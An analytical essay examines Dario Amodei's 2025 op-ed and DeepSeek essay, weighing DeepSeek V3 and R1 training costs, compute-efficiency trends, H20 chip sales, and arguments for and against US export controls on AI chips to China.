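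Breaking Defense compared AI chips to drones, noting that Chinese drones had arguably flooded the world after the United States limited its own drone exports. But China could mass-produce drones, and in early 2025 it could not mass-produce advanced AI chips. The comparison is more worrying for the 2030s than for 2027. Amodei largely accepted this when ChinaTalk put Nvidia's version of the argument to him. He said China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. His answer to the Huawei objection therefore depends on his forecast, and the objection becomes much stronger if powerful AI takes 15 years to arrive.

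### The ASML quotation

Amodei and Pottinger claimed that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment would leave China needing "years if not decades" to catch up in the quality and quantity of its chips. They quoted ASML's chief executive as saying that "these restrictions" would make China "lag 10 to 15 years behind the West".

Christophe Fouquet, who runs ASML, made a narrower claim when he told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that China's lag in chipmaking would come from "banning the export of EUV", according to the machine translation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*. The research firm TrendForce's news service (2024) also tied the remark to EUV machines. ASML was still selling China advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that SMIC used to make Huawei's chips.

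A lag of 10 to 15 years in manufacturing does not mean an equal lag in AI chips. CSIS had put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia, or about two to five years at the pace of Nvidia's releases from 2017 to 2022. Fouquet's remark is better evidence of how many chips SMIC can make than of how good they are, because SMIC's method of making chips without EUV machines is slow.

Fouquet was also an odd person to cite in support of tighter controls. In September 2024 he had called American restrictions increasingly "economically motivated" and said they were getting harder to justify on national security grounds, as van Gerven (2024) reported in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*. ASML earned billions from selling DUV machines to China, so Fouquet had some reason to stress that the existing EUV ban was working. Amodei and Pottinger mentioned neither his earlier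 criticism nor ASML's sales to China.

The estimate may prove too long. By May 2026 there were reports that former ASML engineers in China had partly reverse-engineered EUV technology, according to *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026). But turning a partial copy into a machine that a factory can rely on may take many years. ASML and its partners needed more than 20 years to get from early research to commercial machines.

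### What happened to the hedges

| | Essay, October 2024 | Op-ed, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | "By 2027", "will likely" |
| Tasks it can complete | Tasks lasting hours, days or weeks | Tasks that would take people months or years |
| Value of a lead | Possibly temporary, and "may" become durable | A much stronger position for decades |
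| Limits on its effects | Discussed at length | Not discussed |

The change in task length may be smaller than it looks. If the hours, days and weeks in the essay refer to the AI's own working time, a system running at ten times human speed would do about a year of human work in five weeks.

The claim about a lasting lead changed between the essay and the op-ed. In the essay, Amodei expected powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he thought the effect would be smaller than many people imagine. According to the op-ed, four years of progress would matter for decades because the gains would compound. The two views are compatible, but the essay's view supports a weaker claim about the value of being first.

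"Machines of Loving Grace" described a coalition and the benefits it could share, whereas the op-ed put more weight on American military pre-eminence. An op-ed has little space for qualifications, and in this one Amodei and Pottinger asked new officials to act quickly. Amodei's website lists his essays and posts but leaves out the op-ed.

The firmer forecast may also reflect what Anthropic's leaders really thought. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Jack Clark as saying that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright" about the speed of AI progress. Willison also quotes Clark telling *Politico* that he expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027.

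Amodei's own remarks over the next few weeks were less certain. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said at Davos in January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*. In February he wrote that a country of geniuses would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030, as quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*.

In March, Anthropic's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan cited *Machines of Loving Grace* for the statement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", although the essay itself had said only "could". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the submission's statement and notes that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50 per cent, while others suggest only a substantial chance.

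If China really was 10 to 15 years behind in making advanced chips, export controls would matter just as much if powerful AI arrived in 2030 as in 2027. The earlier date mainly made the decision more urgent for the incoming administration.

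## Amodei's DeepSeek essay: what the model cost

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, two weeks after Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the chip controls appeared to be working. By the end of the month many people believed that a small Chinese company had matched the best American AI for about $6 million. Amodei replied with an essay. The first half discusses what DeepSeek's models had cost and whether anyone should have been surprised.

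### V3, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called "mixture of experts", saves a lot of computation. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests.

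The $6 million figure comes from the same document. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, and used 2.788 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, a caveat that much of the later commentary omitted.

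R1 is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. It came close to OpenAI's o1 in performance. By Epoch AI's count, o1 did better on six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1, and let anyone download R1's weights.

The price gap made R1 look even cheaper to build than it was. Epoch AI thought most of the gap came from OpenAI's large profit margins. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis post by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), suggested that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. The post also pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, to much less excitement.

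On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 per cent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 15 per cent for TSMC's US-listed shares and nearly 8 per cent for ASML's. Nvidia called DeepSeek's work an "excellent AI advancement".

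Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy, while the debate in Washington was about policy. Brookings, a think tank, presented DeepSeek's models as a stark illustration of the limits of export controls, and quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) later made the more careful claim that V3 showed controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier.

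### Why cheaper training leads to bigger budgets

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with the trend in costs. He explained the trend with three "dynamics" of AI development.

The first is scaling. He gave an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so for a cost of *C* million dollars:

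share solved = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(*C*)

The second is what Amodei calls a "compute multiplier", an improvement in the model's design or in how it runs on the hardware that gives the same result for less money. With a 2x multiplier, the company can solve 40 per cent of the tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. Their effects multiply, so two 2x improvements in a year, or about eight of 1.2x, would cut the cost of a given result to a quarter.

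Amodei guessed that costs were falling fourfold each year. In 2020, his team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68x a year. He thought that progress had sped up since then, and that the earlier figure left out gains in efficiency and hardware.

A company with $100 million that finds a 4x efficiency gain can spend $25 million on a model that solves the same 60 per cent of tasks, or the full $100 million on one that solves 72 per cent. Amodei wrote that companies choose the better model, because a more intelligent system is so valuable, and that they then raise their budgets too. On this view, the investors who sold Nvidia's shares were wrong to expect lower spending, and he called the fall in the share price "baffling".

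The scaling laws alone do not establish this. A company can use them to estimate how much more capability it can buy, but whether it buys depends on what customers will pay for the extra 12 points. If they would pay little, the company would keep the savings and order fewer chips. When greater efficiency increases total use of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the idea that month, but that it was closer to the truth than talk of a glut, and they saw DeepSeek's models already pushing up H100 and H200 prices. They had only a few days of evidence, which may have reflected demand for running models more than for training them.

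Amodei's third dynamic is that companies sometimes find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, reinforcement learning. According to Amodei, every company was still spending so little on this stage that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a time, any company with a good pretrained model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

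RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also placed reasoning models early on their scaling curve, and Patel and colleagues likewise expected catching up to take increasingly long. Amodei therefore thought V3 deserved more attention than R1. He praised its engineering, especially how it handled the memory a model uses to keep track of a conversation, and said DeepSeek had pushed mixture of experts further than anyone before.

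### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he described as a mid-sized model, cost "a few $10M's to train". Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. He compared it with V3.

If costs fall fourfold in a year, a company should be able to match a year-old model for a quarter of the price. V3 did not quite match the American models, and Amodei put it about 2x behind on the scaling curve. An equally efficient developer could therefore have reached V3's level with half the compute needed to reach Sonnet's, which halves the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. He considered 2x "quite generous" to DeepSeek. If V3 was further behind, the expected cost would be even lower.

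Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, so the comparison in the table uses assumed figures of $30 million and $50 million. The table also includes two variations on his method.

| Assumption about the trend | Expected saving | V3's expected cost if Sonnet cost $30 million | V3's expected cost if Sonnet cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4x a year, for a full year | 8x | $3.8 million | $6.3 million |
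| Costs fall 4x a year, for 7 to 10 months | 4.5x to 6.3x | $4.7–6.7 million | $7.9–11.1 million |
| Costs fall 2.8x a year, for a full year | 5.7x | $5.3 million | $8.8 million |
| DeepSeek's reported figure | | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |

On Amodei's own numbers, V3 cost somewhat more than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost $30 million, and slightly less if Sonnet cost $50 million. His conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that" is correct only if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, the point at which V3's cost would match the trend. Amodei knew Sonnet's cost, but his readers could not check it.

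The second row uses Amodei's own estimate of the gap between the two models, 7 to 10 months, which he rounded up to a year for the calculation. The third uses Egan's eight-month halving time, or about 2.8x a year. Her figure covers only algorithms, so it is probably too low for a comparison that also includes hardware. In both rows, V3 is roughly on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million and ahead of it if Sonnet cost $50 million.

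Even then, DeepSeek is ahead of the trend by at most a factor of two, which in Amodei's terms is one medium-sized compute multiplier. He was too confident that DeepSeek had not beaten the trend, but his main point stands, because he was answering the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

Differences in accounting could also be that large. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what price per hour "a few $10M's" is based on.

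DeepSeek's V3 looks more efficient when compared with Meta's models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or slightly worse, took 30.84 million GPU hours on superior H100 chips. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. A reader who knew only Meta's published figures would reasonably have thought V3 was a breakthrough, but Amodei was comparing it with a more efficient model whose costs had never been made public.

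Some people also doubted that DeepSeek had reported the $6 million honestly. Amodei accepted the figure, though he noted that outsiders could not verify everything behind it. Epoch AI checked it by estimating how much computation the training required. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In 55 days, 2,048 H800s could have performed up to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek therefore needed only about 23 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity, which is an ordinary rate. If it had hidden a much larger cluster, the reported chips should have looked too few for the job.

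Epoch AI also judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies, slightly less than Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months.

### The cost of a company

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure estimates what renting the chips for one model's final training run would have cost. A company also pays for staff, failed attempts and the experiments that produce its compute multipliers. Multi-head latent attention, the method DeepSeek used to save memory, took a team several months to develop, and the figure excludes that work. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million headline to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as its whole cost. They added that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions from Google and Amazon if training Sonnet had been its main expense.

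Amodei therefore compared whole companies. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and put their cost at around $1 billion. He guessed that this number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. V3's 2,048 chips would be about 4 per cent of that total. At $20,000 each, the price his figures imply, they would cost about $41 million to buy, so the headline figure depended heavily on pricing them by the hour.

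The estimate of 50,000 chips came largely from SemiAnalysis, and Amodei said he could not be certain it was true. Two days after the essay, Patel and colleagues described a fleet of about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. The analysts were confident that the two companies had spent more than $500 million on GPUs over the years, even after export controls. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, quoted the same post as saying $1.3 billion, so the analysts seem to have revised their estimate. These numbers are a rough guide to scale, but they do not independently confirm Amodei's, since he relied on the same analysts.

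Counting chips also overstates DeepSeek's training capacity, because the H20 is much weaker for training than the H100 or H800. If 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, the American companies' lead in training compute was larger than Amodei's factor of two or three. He had said in earlier interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in a footnote to the essay.

His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs was therefore too strong, at least for compute. DeepSeek was still a well-funded company with thousands of chips, though many headlines portrayed it as a low-budget operation. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions on them.

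### DeepSeek's figures for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek had not revealed what R1's second stage of training cost. Amodei thought it was "probably very cheap". Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, with wide uncertainty because DeepSeek had not stated how many practice answers it generated at each step. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left out the figure on purpose, because it would show that the company had more GPUs than it had implied.

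*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work in September 2025, and DeepSeek gave the cost in the supplement. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down the cost at the same $2 an hour used for V3. R1-Zero in the table is an experimental reasoning model that DeepSeek built before R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
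| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The reasoning stage of R1's training added only $294,000, about 5 per cent of V3's cost. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for roughly 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1. This supports Amodei's account of the crossover point, since the sum falls within the $100,000 to $1 million range he had used to illustrate how little companies were spending. It also counts against the suspicion that DeepSeek had needed a large hidden cluster for R1. Peer reviewers cannot inspect a company's usage logs, but the chips, hours and price are at least consistent with one another.

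Some journalists repeated January's mistake. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared R1's $294,000 training cost with Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion to train, and concluded that his claims appeared to have been "completely shot down". But the $294,000 leaves out the cost of training V3, and Amodei was forecasting the cost of future frontier models. He predicts in the essay that the price of a given level of ability will fall while spending at the frontier rises, so R1's low cost is no evidence against his prediction.

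DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Nvidia said it had delivered the H800s before the government restricted them, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. These statements account for the chips behind the published training runs, but not for what else DeepSeek owned or whether it had the H100s that SemiAnalysis reported.

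If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, part of R1's ability came from OpenAI's spending, which would be another hidden cost. Amodei took no position on whether it had. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but said it had not included them deliberately. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

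Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not copied. But other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested to him that DeepSeek had probably not needed to, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What the essay left out

Some readers objected that Amodei never mentions R1-Zero. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning for AI, called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because it removed a human bottleneck. Companies had usually taught models to reason partly by showing them solutions that people had written, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples.

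For each question, the V3 base model produced 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 by starting again from V3 and training it first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

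Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1. That may be a fair comparison of results, but OpenAI had kept its method secret, while DeepSeek published one that other researchers could use. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 applying reinforcement learning to language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Amodei may have found R1 less interesting because Anthropic already knew how to do the same thing, though he did not say so.

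R1-Zero does fit Amodei's argument about spending. If a model can improve by practising on problems that a computer can mark, a company no longer needs people to write out solutions, and it can make more progress by using more chips.

Simon Willison pointed out on the day the essay appeared that Amodei also never mentions DeepSeek's release of its models' weights. Anyone could download R1 without paying for its training and needed only enough chips to run it.

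## Amodei's DeepSeek essay: the argument for keeping chips from China

Amodei called his account of DeepSeek's costs "just a preamble" to his main subject, the chip controls. He argued that DeepSeek's success made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", though many people had decided that they had failed because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models in spite of them. He reasoned that if training gets cheaper, a billion dollars' worth of chips produces a smarter model than before, so it matters more to stop a rival from buying those chips.

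### The six premises

His argument has six steps:

1. Building AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
2. This will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have the chips by then.
4. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting them too.
5. If both countries have such AI, China may pull ahead, because it could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and has a large industrial base.
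6. If only the United States and its allies have it, their temporary lead may become a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.

Amodei called a world in which both the United States and China have powerful AI "bipolar" and one in which only the United States and its allies have it "unipolar". He argued that the outcome depends on whether China can get millions of chips.

| Part of the conclusion | Premises that support it | What follows if they are wrong |
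|---|---|---|
| Chips decide who gets powerful AI | It takes millions of chips, and American companies will have them | China may build it with the chips it has |
| Controls decide who gets the chips | Nothing else can stop China | Controls are one obstacle among several |
| Washington must act now | Powerful AI comes in 2026–2027 | China may be making enough good chips of its own first |
| A unipolar world is worth a great deal | China gains from parity, and an early lead may last | Controls buy a short delay, and a level contest may be tolerable |

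Amodei was most confident about how controls would affect the supply of chips and least confident about what the United States would gain, although that gain is the reason for the policy. He wrote that American companies will "definitely" have the chips and that controls are "the only thing" that can keep them from China. He wrote less firmly that China's advantage in a bipolar world "seems likely" and that there is "at least the possibility" of a lasting American lead.

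In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. Asked what could prevent it, he mentioned a military conflict that cut off the GPU supply and a stock-market fall that left AI companies short of capital. He also thought the industry might need fifty more gigawatts of electricity by 2027, about as much as the US grid added in 2024.

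In a footnote Amodei said he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. He told ChinaTalk that American companies might sell Chinese customers time on a powerful model for drug development or energy research and block requests about weapons, so the companies would decide what China could use the model for. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as "all powerful American-owned AI" or the Chinese-owned kind.

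### How many chips powerful AI needs

Amodei gave no calculation for his figure of millions of chips. In *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China’s Victor Gao*, Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and persistent critic of large language models, immediately replied that nobody knows the figure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thought that with the right software we might build intelligence with hundreds or even dozens of GPUs.

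The brain shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not that anyone will soon work out how to build it. Amodei was predicting what companies could do within three years, using methods they already had. Marcus's point would defeat the case for controls only if someone found a vastly better algorithm in that time and Chinese labs had it too. Even then, a country with more chips could run more copies of the model.

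Analysts who were more sceptical of the controls than Amodei agreed with him about the demand for chips. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a note from the research firm Rhodium Group, tested five assumptions behind US policy and thought several were weak. But they saw DeepSeek's efficiency gains as a complement to computing power and expected other developers to use the same techniques to build bigger models.

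Estimates of when training will need millions of chips vary. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites an expert estimate that training could take millions of GPUs by 2030, three years after Amodei's window closes. By March 2025 Amodei was talking about American companies building "maybe in tens of millions" of chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he still expected the computers that train powerful AI to be big enough by about 2027 to run millions of copies of it. Controls can leak a good deal and still work if training needs tens of millions of chips, but they have much less room for error if it needs one or two million.

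### A million H20s

This complicates the essay's argument, because China was already buying chips in such numbers legally. Nvidia had expected to sell over a million H20s there in 2024, and Anthropic itself later put that year's shipments at roughly a million. Amodei mentioned the H20 only as part of DeepSeek's stock of 50,000 chips and did not give the national total, which was about 20 times that stock.

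Amodei argued that China could not obtain millions of chips by smuggling, because a trade worth $1 billion can be hidden but one worth $10 billion or more is much harder to hide. His argument is sensible, and later estimates of smuggling were nearer the bottom of his range. But Nvidia had expected to earn about $12 billion from H20s in 2024, all through legal sales.

An H20 has about 15 per cent of the power of an H100 by the processing score that BIS uses, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, far below Amodei's threshold. H20s compare much better with H100s at inference, which means running a finished model. If the H20 was the chip that SemiAnalysis had rated faster than the H100 at inference, a million of them could do the inference work of more than a million H100s.

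Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20 was "not suitable for training", though he thought DeepSeek might have used it in the second stage of R1's training, which involves a lot of inference. *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 study, had already reported that Chinese labs were training leading models on lower-quality chips that the rules allowed, including the H20. So the chip was useful for both training and inference, and his recommendation to ban it follows from his own premises. His statement that the controls were "actually working and adapting" fits less well, because the government had left their largest gap open for more than a year.

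Anthropic later judged the Biden administration's record more harshly. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said the administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend the American lead.

Amodei also overstated his case by calling export controls the only obstacle. Beijing was already pressing Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and it kept doing so after Washington relaxed its rules. Because it wants its own chip industry, Beijing may turn down some of the chips Amodei feared it would get.

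### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American labs, and that the controls were not the main reason it had innovated. In March he went further and called its number of chips "roughly on par". But he maintained that the controls worked. Three weeks before the essay, he and Pottinger had cited as evidence a complaint about the chip embargo that almost certainly came from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

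The two claims are compatible if the controls had a larger purpose. Amodei thought they were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not to keep a few tens of thousands from one company, and he expected the gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of computing clusters. Liang's complaint could then be about the models he wanted to build next.

The timing of the controls supports this defence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that they came into full effect only in October 2023, when the H800 loophole closed, and had not yet had time to make much difference. American companies had also barely begun to receive Nvidia's next generation of chips, which China could not buy. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* says Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not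 on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest B200s.

But if the controls had not yet had much effect, DeepSeek's chips are not evidence that they worked. Amodei's evidence was that DeepSeek had a mixture of H800s, H20s and perhaps smuggled H100s, when without the controls it would probably have had only H100s. That shows the controls made its chips worse, but it is weak evidence that they could limit the total number of chips in China, which his argument requires.

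Critics who drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek had a similar difficulty. On the day Amodei published the essay, Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power, and Marcus thought much the same. But if a shortage of chips drove DeepSeek's innovations, the controls were causing a real shortage. Someone cannot claim both that the controls failed to restrict DeepSeek and that they forced it to become efficient without explaining why a mild shortage would have such a large effect.

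Later evidence supports Amodei's forecast of a growing gap in compute better than his description of January 2025. At a summit in Beijing a year later, leading figures in Chinese AI said that limited computing capacity and the American controls were major obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They estimated that US infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's and said the shortage forced them to concentrate on current projects. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. The speakers had reason to overstate the effect of the controls, but saying they were behind also risked putting off customers and investors.

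### Whether a lead would hold

A commenter on a LessWrong post titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that even if the controls left only the United States and its allies able to build powerful AI in 2027, China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. The world would then be unipolar only until the models were stolen.

The commenter also considered another version of Amodei's case, that the thieves would lack the computing power to compete. Amodei's answers to ChinaTalk support this in part. He thought it would be "not that difficult" to run a stolen model, but substantially harder to use it to develop the next one, because its makers had optimised it for their own systems. He called keeping the best models from state hackers for two years "quite challenging", though possible with help from the US government and from AI itself.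 If security fails, chips still determine how many copies of the stolen model China can run. This is a further reason to worry about the H20, which was best at running models.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that the United States and its allies "might take a commanding and long-lasting lead" in everything. In the ChinaTalk interview soon afterwards, he said a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". He also said the plan could not be just to "crush our adversaries", since he doubted that would work. He hoped the United States would use its lead to negotiate some kind of international governance of AI from a position of strength.

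The interview gives a more defensible version of the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article against giving up AI regulation for the sake of the race, argues that technical advantages now last months rather than decades, so any policy that sacrifices something for a lead must explain what a few months would achieve. Amodei did have an answer, which was that the United States could spend part of the time making its own systems safe. But the lead he described in the interview was two years, while the essay alone suggests a chance of one that lasts indefinitely, which would be worth more. The two claims are consistent only if AI speeds up its own development so much that a two-year lead is enough to decide the contest.

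### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticized the essay in early 2025. He returned to it in May 2026, when Anthropic published two new scenarios set in 2028. His second critique, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, quotes the first and makes mostly the same objections to both the essay and the scenarios. He compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma because he thinks it is written with too much certainty and without considering how an opponent would reply.

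Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have kept moving back. Ding wrote that since 2017 he had consistently heard people in AI governance say AGI was two years away. He compared it to Bruno Caboclo, a basketball player who an analyst had joked was "two years away from being two years away". Amodei's forecasts had slipped too. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that on a podcast in 2023 Amodei had predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still predicting it in two to three years.

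A record like this is a good reason to discount a forecaster's dates. It is weaker evidence that powerful AI is a decade or more away, because a forecast can be a year or two early even if the technology improves quickly. AI was proving unsolved theorems by 2026, as Amodei's definition required. Marcus, who called the 2026–2027 dates "made up", offered to bet Amodei $100,000 that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. That deadline is still a year away.

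Ding argues that even if powerful AI arrives on time, it may take decades to change the balance of power. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten "general-purpose technologies", inventions like electricity that find uses across a whole economy, and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics, and much less through striking new weapons.

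Ding considers the reply that AI could be different because it can help build better AI. As a counterexample, he cites OpenAI's report on three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by its AI agents. The engineers' main job became designing the agents' working environment, setting their incentives and building ways to monitor them. Ding reasons that if three engineers at an AI company had to reorganise their work this much, a whole economy or army will need years.

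One reader replied that Amodei was still not taking seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, that prospect has become the leading theory in American labs of how AGI will come about. In this theory, AI does AI research and produces a better AI, which does the research faster. Such a loop would need chips to run both the AIs doing the research and their experiments.

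Ding's history applies less to this loop than to the rest of the economy. The companies that make AI are the first to use it for AI research, so the technology does not have to spread. The same is true of a government agency that uses one model to look for weaknesses in foreign computer systems, although Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. AI does have to spread to factories, hospitals and armies, and there Ding's argument is stronger than Amodei's. Amodei himself had expected most of the benefits he described in "Machines of Loving Grace" to take 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived.

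Amodei claimed, without offering evidence, that China would get more military use than the United States out of equally good AI. Ding says his research on China's "diffusion deficit" in adopting technology contradicts this. China has strong cloud-computing companies such as Alibaba Cloud, but the share of its businesses that use cloud computing is only half that in the United States. He also finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and personnel between civilian and military uses, despite the Chinese government's well-known policy of "military-civil fusion".

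If he is right, a bipolar world is less dangerous for the United States than Amodei thought, because Americans would make better use of the same AI. But cloud computing is only a rough guide. A business that moves to the cloud has to change its own systems, whereas an AI that can do whatever a remote worker does might make many of the changes itself. China's industrial base would also matter more if the important military use of AI is in large numbers of cheap machines. Neither man has shown how these advantages would balance out, so Amodei's fifth premise remains a guess.

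**There are more than two possible futures.** Ding thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression will take root around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see the same mistake in the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. He also denies that there are separate American and Chinese systems to choose between. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship.

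Amodei's 2025 essay bases its two futures on whether China gets millions of chips. But China could also get several hundred thousand good chips and a larger number of poor ones, train models that are some months behind, and run fewer copies of them. That middle case looks more like 2026 than either of Amodei's futures does. Including it would have made his argument for controls less dramatic but in one respect stronger. If there were a single threshold, a big enough leak would make controls pointless, whereas in the middle case controls that leak could still limit how much AI China can use.

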